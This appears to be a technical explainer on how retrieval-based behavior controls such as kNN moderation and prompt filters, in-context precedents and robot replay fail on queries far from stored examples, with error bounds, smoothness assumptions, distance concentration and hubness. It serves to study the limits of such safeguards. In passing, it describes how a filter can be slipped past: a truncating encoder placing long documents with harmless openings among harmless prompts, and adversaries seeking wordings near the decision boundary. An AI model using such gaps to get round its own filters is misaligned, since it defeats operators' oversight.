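# How retrieval-based behavior control fails on queries far from its stored examples

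## What retrieval-based behavior control is

Retrieval-based behavior control decides how an AI system acts on an input by looking up stored examples of similar inputs and using the label, written response or recorded movement attached to them. Companies and researchers have built such systems to moderate posts, screen prompts sent to chatbots, help language models decide refund claims and move robot arms. All of them rest on the nearest-neighbor estimate, an old idea from statistics that takes the most similar known cases as the best guide to a new one. This works well when similar cases exist. But a search for the nearest examples always finds some, however different they are from the input, so a system with no further check treats an input unlike anything in its memory the same way it treats a near copy of a stored example.

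### The parts of the system

*CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a moderation system from the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu in which all the usual parts are easy to see. It sorts posts that may stir up hostility between men and women into four levels of risk.

Retrieval starts with an encoder, a model that turns each input into a vector (a long list of numbers), so that the distance between two vectors measures how similar the inputs are. The results depend a good deal on what the encoder is given. In CaseLaw, a separate model first condenses each post into a short structured text that keeps the suspicious phrases word for word. On a test set of 2,000 posts, 86% of the system's "safe" verdicts were correct with this text, compared with 66% when Lu and colleagues gave the same encoder the raw posts.

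The vectors go into the store, the collection of examples from which the system retrieves. Papers also call it a bank, a library or a memory. CaseLaw's store holds 40,000 past posts, each with its vector, original text, current label, a written reason for that label and a similarity threshold. Store sizes vary widely. The prompt filter in *kNNGuard* (Abdelfattah, Nasiri and Garraghan, 2026) uses 50 examples of each class, while the robot system in *Reflex* (2026) searches 228,160 entries.

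The query is the new input on which the system must act, and the system measures its distance from each stored example. Many systems use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Cosine distance is one minus cosine similarity. Robots need a more elaborate measure because a robot's situation has several parts. *How Much of Your VLA is kNN* (Grachev, LaRocque and Moured, 2026) adds up separate distances for the camera images, the state of the arm, the instruction, the time elapsed and the recent past, each with its own scale and weight. Whatever the formula, the neighbor distance is the distance from the query to its nearest stored example, or to its k-th nearest.

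k is the number of examples the system retrieves. With k = 1, a single odd example can decide the outcome. In the robot experiments of Grachev and colleagues, replaying only the nearest demonstration succeeded in 78.6% of trials, against roughly 89% to 93% for any k between 4 and 32. CaseLaw uses k = 16. Raising k from 4 to 16 increased the share of unsafe posts it caught from 73% to 82%, and raising it to 24 added only two more points. Because the designer fixes k in advance, the search returns 16 cases for every query, even when some or all of them are far from it.

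Last, a rule combines what the search has returned. Write yᵢ = 1 if the i-th retrieved example says "refuse" and yᵢ = 0 if it says "allow". The score of a query q is then

score(q) = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₖyₖ,

where the weights w add up to 1. Equal weights make the score a plain share of votes. Unequal weights usually favor nearer examples, and statisticians call an estimate of this kind a local average. In kNNGuard, as Ronchetti (2026), in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, sets it out, the 13 nearest prompts vote with weights inversely proportional to their distance. CaseLaw counts votes equally but adds a condition of entry: a retrieved case votes only if its similarity to the query reaches that case's own threshold, and if no case qualifies, the post goes to a human reviewer. The kNNGuard rule has no such condition. Its 13 neighbors always vote.

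Turning a score into a decision requires a cutoff. Researchers can evaluate the scores without choosing one by using the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive, such as a harmful prompt, scores higher than a randomly chosen negative. Suppose three harmful prompts score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two harmless ones score 0.5 and 0.1. The harmful prompt scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Because the AUROC averages over all the queries in a test, it can be high even when the scores fail completely on a kind of query that is rare in the test.

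### Three forms

The most direct form takes a vote among the labels of the nearest stored examples. CaseLaw does this, as does a filter that allows or refuses a prompt based on the labels of its nearest stored prompts.

In another form, the retrieved examples go into a language model's prompt as demonstrations, and the model writes the answer. In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a model received a borderline request to refund a computer game, along with the refund policy and three similar past cases. It approved the refund in none of six tries when the past cases were labeled "deny", and in all six when the same cases were labeled "approve". Meta's moderation classifier, described in *Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024), works similarly, as does the method used in *In-Context Alignment* (Han, 2023)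 to get an untuned model to follow instructions. Many software agents also keep a record of past tasks and retrieve the most similar ones as examples for the next task. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that the more similar a new task is to a retrieved one, the more similar the agent's output tends to be to the old output, whether good or bad.

The remaining form replays a stored action. The robot of Grachev and colleagues compares its situation with about 137,000 recorded moments from human demonstrations and blends the short movement sequences that followed the nearest ones. It completes 91.7% of the trials on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated manipulation tasks, with no trained control policy. A simpler version, from *Demystifying Diffusion Policies* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025), returns the single movement sequence paired with the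 closest stored image.

A vote or a replay is a fixed calculation on whatever the search returns. The prompt form is harder to analyze because the written policy and the language model's training can also influence its output, sometimes against the demonstrations. All these forms rely on an assumption that the survey *In-Context Learning for Robots* (2026) states for robots: "proximity in a representation implies compatible control." The other forms make the same assumption about labels or responses.

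### Why people use it

The main attraction is that behavior can be changed quickly. If a moderation system misses a new kind of abuse, an operator can add a few labeled examples, and the behavior changes as soon as the index includes them. According to Chen and colleagues, this takes minutes to hours, while retraining takes days to weeks. Lu and colleagues tested a larger change by revising the moderation policy so that 10,000 of the 50,000 posts in their benchmark received a different label. They then updated the store without changing any model. Precision, averaged over the four risk levels, fell only from 84.6% to 82.9%.

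Operators can also trace a decision to the examples behind it. In *RAR*, Buonocore and Parimbelli (2025) add flagged documents to the database of a question-answering system and refuse any query that retrieves them prominently, so a moderator who doubts a refusal can open the document that triggered it. In a test, their filter blocked 89% of unsafe questions, compared with 69% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet's own refusals, but it also refused about a quarter of the safe ones. The test favored the filter because the flagged documents covered the same 98 subtopics as the test questions, so the database contained documents related to the unsafe questions. Buonocore and Parimbelli name coverage as the key limitation.

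Retrieval also reduces the training needed. In *Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day*, Dreczkowski, Vitiello and colleagues (2025) used a retrieval-based method to teach a robot 1,000 everyday tasks in less than 24 hours of a human demonstrator's time. A store of examples can also remain in use after the model is replaced, which is one reason Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Case Repositories*, proposed publicly judged cases as precedents for AI behavior. Retrieval-based systems may still need some initial training. The model that condenses posts for CaseLaw was trained on 100,000 annotated posts, and Meta's classifier is a fine-tuned language model, but operators don't have to retrain them each time a policy changes.

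### Six requests and two queries

Suppose a bank runs a chat assistant behind a small label-vote filter whose store holds six requests. To keep the geometry easy to picture, the encoder produces only two numbers per request instead of the usual hundreds or thousands, and distance is measured in a straight line. Two queries arrive. The encoder places "How much is in my account right now?" at (6, 1.5) and "Translate this ransom note into Portuguese" at (16, 10).

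| Stored request | Label | Position | Distance to balance query | Distance to ransom query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is my account balance? | allow | (6, 1) | 0.5 | 13.5 |
| How much do I have in savings? | allow | (6, 2) | 0.5 | 12.8 |
| How do I order a new card? | allow | (8, 4) | 3.2 | 10.0 |
| Help me sign in as my ex-husband. | refuse | (1, 1) | 5.0 | 17.5 |
| How do I open an account under a false name? | refuse | (1, 2) | 5.0 | 17.0 |
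| How do I split a deposit so that nobody reports it? | refuse | (2, 1) | 4.0 | 16.6 |

With k = 3, the search for the balance query returns the three requests at the top of the table, two of which are very close to it. All three are labeled "allow", so the refusal score is 0 and the assistant answers. The search for the ransom note returns the same three requests in a different order. The refusal score is again 0, so the assistant translates the note.

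Weighting the votes by distance does not change either result. With inverse-distance weights, the neighbors of the balance query count for 1/0.5, 1/0.5 and 1/3.2, or 2, 2 and 0.31, while those of the ransom note count for only 0.10, 0.08 and 0.07. But the rule divides each weight by the total so that the weights add up to 1. This preserves only the relative distances, and "allow" still gets the whole vote in both cases. Vote agreement (how one-sided the labels of the retrieved neighbors are) gives no warning either, since both votes are unanimous. Only the neighbor distance separates the two queries, at 0.5 for the balance query and 10 for the ransom note. The filter computes this distance before the vote but then discards it.

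The "allow" also depends on where the encoder happened to place the ransom note. If the encoder had put it at (−8, −8), the three nearest requests would have been the forbidden ones, and the filter would have refused by a unanimous but equally arbitrary vote.

### What "far" can mean

The ransom note is far from the store in the plainest sense, which is that its neighbor distance is large. The system can compute this distance from the query and the store alone when the query arrives, but the distance doesn't explain why no stored example is closer.

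The gap may exist because stored examples are rare in that region. If the bank fills its store from real conversations and one in ten thousand concerns a dead customer's account, a store of 10,000 requests will contain about one such case. A new question about an inheritance may be far from every stored example, or it may be close to that one. If it is close, the second nearest example is still far away, so a sound answer depends on a single label. More conversations from the same source will help, but slowly, since 100,000 of them would contain about ten such cases.

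In other regions, collecting more examples doesn't help, because the process that fills the store cannot produce the ones that are missing. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (Zhang, Lipton and colleagues, 2021) describes a startup developing a blood test for a disease that mostly affects older men. The startup had samples from patients, but healthy older men were hard to recruit, so it used blood from university students as the healthy samples. Recruiting more students would not have added any healthy older men. A prompt filter whose stored prompts are all short has the same kind of gap for long documents. Neighbor distance alone does not distinguish such a gap from a region with few examples, and the encoder may even hide the gap. The sentence encoder in the standard kNNGuard cuts off every text after 256 tokens (word fragments), so a long document with a harmless opening can land among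 harmless short prompts.

Either kind of gap does the most damage when the queries as a whole shift toward it. Under covariate shift, the inputs met in use have a different distribution from the stored ones, but the right answer to each input stays the same. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs using photographs and is then given only cartoons. The old labels remain true, because a cartoon cat is still a cat, but the labeled photographs may be too far from the cartoons to be useful.

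The textbook uses the term concept shift for a different problem, a change in the right answer itself. Its example is the names for soft drinks, which vary across the United States. The policy revision in the CaseLaw experiment caused this kind of shift, because the posts stayed the same and only the correct labels changed. An operator who had left the store alone would have retrieved an identical post, at distance zero, and given the wrong verdict. Lu and colleagues tested a similar case, in which a language model's retrieved examples kept their old labels, and its precision on medium-risk posts fell from 64.6% to 47.6% after the revision. Someone has to correct the labels, because measuring distance cannot detect this error and adding examples to the empty regions of the store does not fix it.

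## Bound the error at a single query

The neighbor distance separates the bank's two queries, but it does not measure how wrong either answer could be. Bounding the error at a query requires an assumption about how fast the right answer can change between a stored example and that query. With that assumption, the bound follows from a few lines of algebra, and we can also show that no other method using the same store could guarantee a much tighter one.

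### The two estimates

Let f(x) be the right score for an input x. For a refusal filter, f(x) can be the share of careful reviewers who would refuse x, so it lies between 0 and 1. Nobody observes f directly. Each stored example xᵢ has a label yᵢ, which is one reviewer's verdict and equals f(xᵢ) plus noise that averages zero. If one reviewer in ten would disagree with the rest, f is 0.1 or 0.9 and the variance of a single label is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Let σ² be an upper limit on this variance.

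Number the n stored examples from nearest to farthest, so that d₁ is the distance from the query q to its nearest example and dₖ the distance to the k-th. The k-nearest-neighbor estimate averages the first k labels:

score(q) = (y₁ + y₂ + … + yₖ) / k.

The Nadaraya-Watson estimate, which Nadaraya and Watson proposed separately in 1964, averages over the whole store and gives nearer examples more weight:

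score(q) = [K(d₁/h)·y₁ + … + K(dₙ/h)·yₙ] / [K(d₁/h) + … + K(dₙ/h)].

Here h is the bandwidth, the distance over which an example counts toward the estimate, and K is the kernel, a function that turns a distance measured in bandwidths into a weight between 0 and 1. *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (Chen and Shah, 2018) gives two standard kernels. The Gaussian kernel, K(s) = exp(−s²/2), gives an example one bandwidth away a weight of 0.61 and an example three bandwidths away a weight of 0.01. The other kernel is 1 up to one bandwidth and 0 beyond it, so the estimate is a plain average of the examples within distance h. CaseLaw's vote resembles the second kernel, except that each stored case has its own radius.

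### The bound

The smoothness condition limits how much the right score can differ between any two inputs x and x′:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · distance(x, x′)^β.

L sets how steep f may be, and β (0 < β ≤ 1) sets how the limit grows with distance. Mathematicians call this Hölder continuity, or Lipschitz continuity when β = 1. With L = 0.5 and β = 1, the right scores of two requests one unit apart can differ by at most 0.5.

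The error of the k-nearest-neighbor estimate has two parts:

score(q) − f(q) = average of [yᵢ − f(xᵢ)] + average of [f(xᵢ) − f(q)],

where both averages run over the k neighbors. The first part is label noise. If the reviewers err independently, their errors partly cancel, and the variance of the average is at most σ²/k. The second part, the bias, is the error that would remain if every label were perfect. Each of its terms is at most L·dᵢ^β. Writing r for dₖ, the distance to the k-th neighbor, no term can exceed L·r^β, and so neither can their average. Squaring the error also produces a product of the two parts, but this product averages out to zero because the noise does. That leaves

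average squared error at q ≤ (L·r^β)² + σ²/k.

Ayano (2011), in *Rates of convergence for nearest neighbor estimators with the smoother regression function*, makes the same split with the positions of the query and the stored examples held fixed. The bound therefore holds wherever the examples came from and however far the query is from them, provided the smoothness condition still holds at that distance. However, the system must choose its neighbors without looking at their labels. *A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift* (2026) lets k vary from query to query under that restriction. *Minimax Optimal Algorithms with Fixed-k-Nearest Neighbors* (2022) has a similar bias bound for a store divided into several parts, each searched for its own k neighbors. In that bound, the largest of the parts' neighbor distances replaces r.

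Suppose β = 1, L = 0.5 and σ² = 0.09. The table gives the square root of the bound, which is on the same scale as the score.

| Distance r to the k-th neighbor | Bias limit L·r | Root error, k = 9 | Root error, k = 900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| 1.2 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.60 |

A system that gives every query a score of 0.5 is off by at most 0.5, since f lies between 0 and 1. With nine neighbors, the error bound for retrieval exceeds 0.5 once r passes about 0.98. At r = 1.2, using a hundred times as many neighbors lowers the bound by only 0.01, because averaging reduces the noise term but not the bias term. This comparison still overstates the benefit of large k because it keeps r fixed. In a real store, raising k brings in more distant examples, which increases r.

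A small k increases the error from noise. At k = 1, the robot replays only the nearest demonstration, including the full noise σ² of that recording. This may be part of why Grachev and colleagues' robot did better with four neighbors than with one.

The bound is loose when a few neighbors are much closer than the k-th. For any weights w₁, …, wₖ that add up to 1 and depend only on the distances, the same derivation gives a bias of at most L·(w₁d₁^β + … + wₖdₖ^β) and a noise term of σ²·(w₁² + … + wₖ²). The bank's balance query had neighbors at distances 0.5, 0.5 and 3.2. With β = 1, equal weights limit its bias to 1.4·L and inverse-distance weights limit it to 0.7·L. For the ransom note, inverse-distance weights only lower the limit from 12.1·L to 11.9·L, because there are no near examples to favor.

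### Why no other method can promise much more

One might hope that a cleverer method would get around the bias term. To see why it can't, consider two rules for how the system ought to behave. Under rule A, the right score is the same number c everywhere. Rule B agrees with A except inside a ball around the query whose radius is d₁, the distance to the nearest stored example. Inside the ball, the right score under B is

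c + L·(d₁ − distance(x, q))^β.

Rule B rises from c at the edge of the ball to c + L·d₁^β at the query q. It satisfies the smoothness condition because the bump depends only on an input's distance from q, and two inputs' distances from q can't differ by more than the distance between the inputs.

Every stored example lies on the edge of the ball or outside it, so the two rules agree on all of them. Reviewers would therefore produce the same labels, noise included, whether they followed A or B. A method that computes its score from the store must then give q the same score in both cases. But the right scores at q differ by L·d₁^β, so the method errs by at least half of that under one of the rules. With L = 0.5, d₁ = 1.2 and β = 1, the right scores might be 0.2 and 0.8, and the method's error would be at least 0.3 under one of the rules.

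A worse case uses two rules that start from c = ½, one with a bump upward and the other with an equal dip. This doubles the gap between the rules, up to a maximum of 1. At d₁ = 1.2, one rule gives certain refusal and the other certain permission, though both satisfy the smoothness condition. Always answering ½ guarantees an error of at most 0.5 there, and no method can guarantee less.

The argument also applies to a neural network trained on the store. The stored labels fit both rules equally well, so only other information can separate them, such as a written policy, a language model's general knowledge, or a stronger assumption about f. That information needs separate justification because it doesn't come from the labels.

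### Sharp boundaries

Behavior rules fit the smoothness condition badly. A bank should answer "How do I reset my password?" and refuse "How do I reset my wife's password?" If the encoder places these similarly worded requests 0.1 apart, L must be at least 10, and the bias limit exceeds 0.5 for any neighbor more than 0.05 away. No finite L is large enough near the point where a hard rule switches from "allow" to "refuse".

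This objection is damaging if the system needs an accurate score, but a filter usually needs only the correct side of ½, which is an easier problem. Chen and Shah point out that if f fluctuates wildly near a query but stays above ½ throughout, a majority vote will very likely be right even though the score might be far off.

For decisions, a condition on distance can replace smoothness. Let m be the distance from the query to the boundary, that is, to the nearest input whose right answer is the opposite. If the k-th neighbor is closer than m, every neighbor has the same right answer as the query, and the vote fails only if most of the labels are wrong. With nine neighbors and independent labels that are each wrong one time in ten, the vote fails about 0.09% of the time.

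Chen and Shah prove a version that allows some neighbors to be on the wrong side. It requires the average label around the query, at every radius out to the neighbors, to be at least Δ beyond ½ on the correct side. If so, label noise overturns the vote with probability at most 2·exp(−2kΔ²), which is less than 0.1% for k = 25 and Δ = 0.4.

The system cannot compute m without knowing the right answer to the query, which is what it is trying to find. The ransom note's three neighbors, at distances 10 to 13.5, all have the label "allow". If "allow" were also right for the ransom note, the nearest opposite example would be 16.6 away and the condition might well hold. Since the right answer is "refuse", the boundary lies closer than the first neighbor. The system cannot tell from the store which case applies.

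The problem is milder for some kinds of data, which have few inputs near the boundary. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured how close images of different classes come to each other in four standard datasets. They defined the distance between two images as the largest difference in any pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. In CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, no test image was closer than 0.22 to a training image of another class. That is about seven times the change researchers typically make to an image when trying to fool a classifier on this dataset. Two of the other datasets had a few exceptions, such as duplicate images with different labels.

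If classes are at least some distance s apart, any query of a known class that lies less than s from a correctly labeled example must share that example's label. Yang and colleagues also prove that when classes are separated, a smooth score can classify every input correctly, because it can change gradually across the gap. But their ideal classifier uses the distance to everything that could belong to a class, while a nearest-neighbor rule uses only the distance to stored examples, and the two coincide only with unlimited data.

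We can't safely assume that text requests have such gaps. Changing one word can reverse the right answer, as in the password example, and people trying to get past a filter have a reason to look for wordings near the boundary.

### Why L is rarely known

Even where smoothness is plausible, the bound needs a value for L. Chen and Shah acknowledge that the theory is hard for practitioners to use because the smoothness constants are typically difficult to estimate for a real dataset.

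The steepest change between any two correctly labeled examples in the store gives a lower bound on L. In the bank's store, the closest pair with opposite labels is 4 units apart, so if both labels are right, the slope between them is 1/4 and L is at least that large. It may be much larger, because the right score can change more steeply between the examples or in regions where the store has none.

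Label noise causes the reverse error, an estimate of L that is too high. Two paraphrases 0.01 apart with opposite labels imply an L of 100, even if a reviewer clicked the wrong button. *Robust Pair–Restricted Lipschitz Regression with Global–Local Transfer* (2026) describes the same problem for noisy measurements, where fitting every value exactly can require an unnecessarily large L. It replaces the observed values with fitted ones that stay close to the data but vary less. This makes the estimate of L less sensitive to bad labels, but it cannot show how steep f is in a region without examples.

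Medical statisticians face a similar gap when they ask what would happen under treatments that no patient in their data received. *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* (2026) treats L as a sensitivity parameter, a number that the analyst must supply because there is no data to check it against outside the covered region. A larger L gives wider bounds.

An operator can similarly calculate how large L can be before the bias limit reaches 0.5. For the balance query, with its average neighbor distance of 1.4, that value is 0.36. For the ransom note it is 0.05, even if only the nearest neighbor counts. The stored labels already show that L is at least 0.25, so the bound is useless for the ransom note whatever the true value is. The balance query passes at 0.25 but would fail if L were 0.4, so a lower limit on L can rule a query out but can't confirm that it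 passes.

### An interval in place of a single score

Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, replace the unknown L with an assumption about derivatives. In its simplest form, the assumption is that f changes no faster in any direction outside the data than it does somewhere inside. The data then give the steepest and shallowest slopes in each direction. Extending the steepest slope from a covered point to the query gives an upper limit on f there, and extending the shallowest gives a lower limit. The method does this for every covered point and keeps the tightest limits.

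Suppose the inputs vary along a single line and the data cover positions 0 to 4. The right score rises everywhere by between 0 and 0.1 per unit, and it is 0.3 at position 4. At position 7, the score must therefore lie between 0.3 and 0.6. Pfister and Bühlmann prove that the midpoint, here 0.45, minimizes the worst-case squared error, for the same reason that one half was the safest answer to the harsher pair of rules. The midpoint is at most 0.15 from the true score. A plain smoothness condition with L = 0.1 would also let the score fall, which widens the interval to between 0 and 0.6 and doubles the worst error to 0.3. Within the data the interval shrinks to a point, and it can do the same far outside the data if the slope is constant.

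Pfister and Bühlmann first tested the method on artificial data that satisfied their assumption. They removed a quarter of the range of each input variable and fitted several standard regression methods to the rest. For the three flexible methods (random forests, support vector machines and neural networks), the estimated limits approached the true ones as the samples grew from 100 to 1,600 points. Linear regression could not fit the bent functions, and its limits did not converge. They then ranked test points, half of them from the removed regions, by how safe a prediction seemed. Ranking by distance to the nearest example kept the error low only for the half inside the data. Ranking by the width of the interval between the limits kept it low for about three quarters of the points, because the slopes determined the answer in some of the removed regions.

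The experiments also used two real datasets, predicting the dry mass of a tree's foliage from its crown area and an abalone's age from eight measurements. The intervals were meant to contain the true value 80% of the time. Standard methods came close to 80% when the held-out data was chosen at random, but their coverage fell below the target on some of the splits where a whole range of crown areas or shell lengths was held out. Conformal calibration, which adjusts intervals on held-out data to guarantee their overall coverage, did not prevent this, because its guarantee does not extend to inputs outside the observed range. The versions with extrapolation limits avoided the shortfall, but their intervals were somewhat too wide.

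These results support the method for smooth physical quantities with a few inputs. They are weaker evidence for a behavior control, whose encoder may produce hundreds of numbers per input. Slopes are hard to estimate in that many dimensions, and a sharp boundary between "allow" and "refuse" violates the assumption. Pfister and Bühlmann call the assumption uncheckable. Good coverage in the held-out ranges suggests that the assumption held there, but an operator would still have to assume it holds in the next gap.

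Under other assumptions, guarantees are possible even when every test input lies outside the training data. *Into the danger zone* (2026) proves such bounds for a restricted class of functions and a region chosen in advance. It also finds that getting the fastest improvement from more data means accepting exponential instability.

### How slowly more examples help

If stronger assumptions are hard to defend, the remaining option is to store more examples so that the neighbors are closer. Chen and Shah prove how many examples are enough for a given query. Suppose the operator wants an error of at most 0.2 with 95% confidence, and L = 0.5 and β = 1 as before. Their theorem requires at least 220 neighbors, all within a distance of 0.2. If one stored conversation in ten thousand falls that close to the query, the store needs about 4.4 million examples, roughly a hundred times as many as CaseLaw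 has. The theorem's bound is conservative, so a smaller store may be enough.

For the average error over many queries there is a classical rate. Suppose n examples spread evenly over a space of d dimensions and the queries do the same. The distance to the k-th neighbor then grows in proportion to (k/n)^(1/d), which makes the squared bias proportional to (k/n)^(2β/d), while the noise term is σ²/k. The best k makes the two about equal, and the average squared error then shrinks in proportion to

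n^(−2β/(2β+d)).

Stone proved in 1982 that no method can improve on this rate in the worst case. Ayano notes that the nearest-neighbor estimate was already known to attain it for β up to 1, and extends the result to somewhat smoother functions, up to 1.5 on a smoothness scale that continues β past 1. Above 1.5, no nearest-neighbor estimate can attain the rate.

The rate describes error averaged over queries distributed like the store, so the average can fall steadily while the error at one distant query does not change. Under covariate shift, the rate also depends on how often stored examples fall near the queries, as Trottner showed in *Covariate shift in nonparametric regression with Markovian design* (2023).

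The dimension d affects the rate most. With β = 1, halving the typical error requires 2^(d+2) times as many examples, which is 16 times as many in two dimensions, 4,096 times in ten and about four million times in twenty. Here d can be the intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which the data vary, which is often much smaller than the length of the encoder's vectors. The rate would be too slow to be useful if d had to be that full length.

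## Check that the distance separates near from far

The error bound grows with the neighbor distance, so it separates covered queries from uncovered ones only if related inputs lie much closer together than unrelated ones. Two coordinates were enough to show this gap for the bank's six requests. Real encoders use many more dimensions, where the distances between unrelated points tend to become nearly equal. This effect, called distance concentration, can leave the nearest stored example barely closer than the rest.

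### Why distances become nearly equal

Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999), in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, proved the standard result. Take a fixed number of stored points, drawn independently from one distribution, and a query chosen independently of them. Let D be the distance from the query to a stored point when the vectors have m coordinates. Suppose that for some fixed p > 0, the variance of Dᵖ divided by the square of its mean goes to zero as m grows. Then for any ε > 0, however small, the probability that

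distance to the farthest point ≤ (1 + ε) · distance to the nearest point

approaches 1. The condition pushes every distance, relative to its average, toward the same value. Since the number of points is fixed, the smallest and largest distances go there too.

The theorem does not give the speed. Lopez Fune (2026), in *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces*, derives it for independent coordinates, and the Gaussian case takes only a few steps. Let every coordinate of every point be an independent normal draw with mean 0 and variance 1. The difference between two points in one coordinate then has variance 2, and its square has mean 2 and variance 8. Summing over m coordinates gives a squared distance with mean 2m and standard deviation √(8m), so its relative spread is √(8m)/(2m) = √(2/m). Taking a square root halves a small relative spread, which leaves

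standard deviation of distance / mean distance ≈ 1/√(2m).

The mean distance is about √(2m), so the standard deviation stays near 1 in any dimension while the mean grows. For cosine similarity, the sum of products in the numerator has a standard deviation of √m, and the product of the two lengths in the denominator is about m. Cosines between unrelated points therefore scatter around 0 with a standard deviation of about 1/√m.

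| Coordinates m | Mean distance | Spread of distance, relative to mean | Spread of cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| 384 | 27.7 | 0.036 | 0.051 |
| 2,560 | 71.6 | 0.014 | 0.020 |

The coordinates don't have to be independent for the condition to hold. Beyer and colleagues show that it also holds in one example where every coordinate is correlated with all the others, and in another where each added coordinate varies less than the last. It fails when all the points lie on a line, however many coordinates describe them. In simulations with a million evenly spread points, the farthest point was about ten million times as far away as the nearest in one dimension, but only four times as far in 20 dimensions. Points on a plane behaved like two-dimensional data even when each had 100 coordinates.

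### Small changes reorder the neighbors

Suppose a store holds 10,000 examples, none related to the query, and the vectors have 384 random coordinates. The best cosine will be about 0.20, nearly four standard deviations above zero, and the second-best will typically be only about 0.01 lower. Rewording the query, or cutting it at a different place if it is a long document, could move one score by 0.01 more than the other and swap their ranks.

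Lopez Fune tested this on sets of 500 synthetic points with 2 to 10,000 coordinates per point. As the number of coordinates rose, a small disturbance changed the top result more often and the retrieved sets overlapped less. These points had no clusters and no meaning, so the experiment isolates the effect of geometry and probably overstates how severe the problem is for real text.

Unrelated examples are much less likely to outrank a stored example that is related to the query. With 384 coordinates, a paraphrase at cosine 0.8 is almost 16 standard deviations above the average unrelated example. Concentration therefore mainly harms retrieval for queries without a close match.

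### A cutoff means little from one encoder to another

In the Gaussian model, unrelated inputs have an average cosine of 0. Many real encoders are anisotropic, meaning their vectors favor some directions over others, so the average can be far from 0. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) measured this average for 19 text encoders on sentences from seven datasets. Among encoders trained to compare texts, random pairs of sentences had an average cosine of 0.02 with all-MiniLM-L6, 0.31 with BGE-large and 0.70 with E5-large. With GPT-2, a plain language model, the average was 0.996. A rule that accepts neighbors with a cosine above 0.7 would be strict with all-MiniLM-L6, but with E5-large it might accept half of all unrelated sentences.

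A high average similarity does not by itself ruin the ranking. E5-large spreads its variance over many directions, and on encoders like it, none of the 18 other similarity measures that Parupudi tried beat cosine by a useful margin. But in GPT-2, one of the 768 coordinates holds 41% of the variance, so two sentences look alike whenever they agree on that coordinate. Across nine encoders with similarly concentrated variance, removing the ten dominant directions raised the average rank correlation between cosine and the reference similarity labels from 0.32 to 0.42. On the ten well-spread encoders, the same step made cosine slightly worse because the dominant directions carried useful information.

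Operators who replace an encoder have to measure distances again with the new one, even if it ranks examples as well as the old one did.

### Hubs

High dimension can also make a few stored examples, called hubs, appear among the nearest neighbors of very many queries that they don't resemble. The usual way to find hubs is to compute each example's k-occurrence, the number of queries that have it among their k nearest neighbors. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, studied how the distribution of these counts changes in high dimension. With Q queries and n stored examples, the average count is kQ/n. Hubs have counts far above this average, and examples with a count of zero are called antihubs.

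Gaussian points show how hubs arise. Two independent points lie in almost perpendicular directions from the center, so by Pythagoras the squared distance between them is roughly the sum of their squared distances from the center. A stored point slightly closer to the center than the others is therefore slightly closer to nearly every query. With 384 coordinates and 10,000 stored points, the most central point would be among the ten nearest for roughly one query in ten, about a hundred times as often as if all stored points were retrieved equally.

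Salvy, Talbot and Thirion explain in *GICDM* (2026) that deleting hubs only turns the next most central points into hubs, and that a larger sample doesn't help. Hubs form because density is uneven and a point's neighbors tend to lie toward the denser region. Points spread evenly over a sphere have no hubs, even in high dimension. Scaling vectors to equal length puts them on a sphere but does not spread them evenly, and on real embeddings it reduced hubs without removing them.

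Measurements on real data vary widely. Most of those by Salvy and colleagues are for image encoders, and so is the count in *MINER* (2026), which covers searches of an image gallery. For text, *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs* (Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni, 2025) compared 20-word passages using the internal vectors of language models, and *HypRAG* (2026) searched passages from MS MARCO, a standard retrieval dataset.

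| Data | Encoder | Search | Most retrieved | Never retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | DINOv2 (Salvy and colleagues) | 5 nearest to each image, four datasets | Top 1% of images: 4.4 to 6.5 times the average | 10–14% |
| Images | DINOv3 (Salvy and colleagues) | Same | Top 1% of images: 8.0 to 10.1 times the average | 20–26% |
| Images | SigLIP 2 (*MINER*) | 10 nearest of 3,248 images, 8,231 queries | Top image: 212 times; average 25 | 1.6% |
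| Text | Llama-3-8B (Nielsen and colleagues) | 10 nearest to each of 50,000 passages, three datasets | Top passage: 223 to 323 times; average 10 | – |
| Text | Pythia-6.9B (Nielsen and colleagues) | Same | Top passage: 630 to 918 times; average 10 | – |
| Text | Encoder using one summary token per passage (*HypRAG*) | 10 nearest of 100,000 passages, 6,980 queries | – | 97% |

Without hubs, the top 1% of images in the DINO tests would appear slightly more than twice as often as the average, and fewer than 1% of images would never appear. The baseline for the 97% is different because the 6,980 queries had only 69,800 places to fill, so even a random choice would have left out about half the passages. The result is still severe, since about 2,550 passages filled every place. The language-model figures come from vectors that were not trained for similarity search, so a dedicated text encoder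 may do better.

In a label-vote filter, a mislabeled hub spreads its error to unrelated queries, while an antihub has no influence. If a fifth of a 40,000-case store were antihubs, 8,000 labels would never affect a vote. An operator who adds an example to fix a mistake should therefore check that the search returns it. Unusual queries may increase hubness. In *Robust Test-time Video-Text Retrieval* (2026), disturbing the queries, for instance with random noise, increased it sharply.

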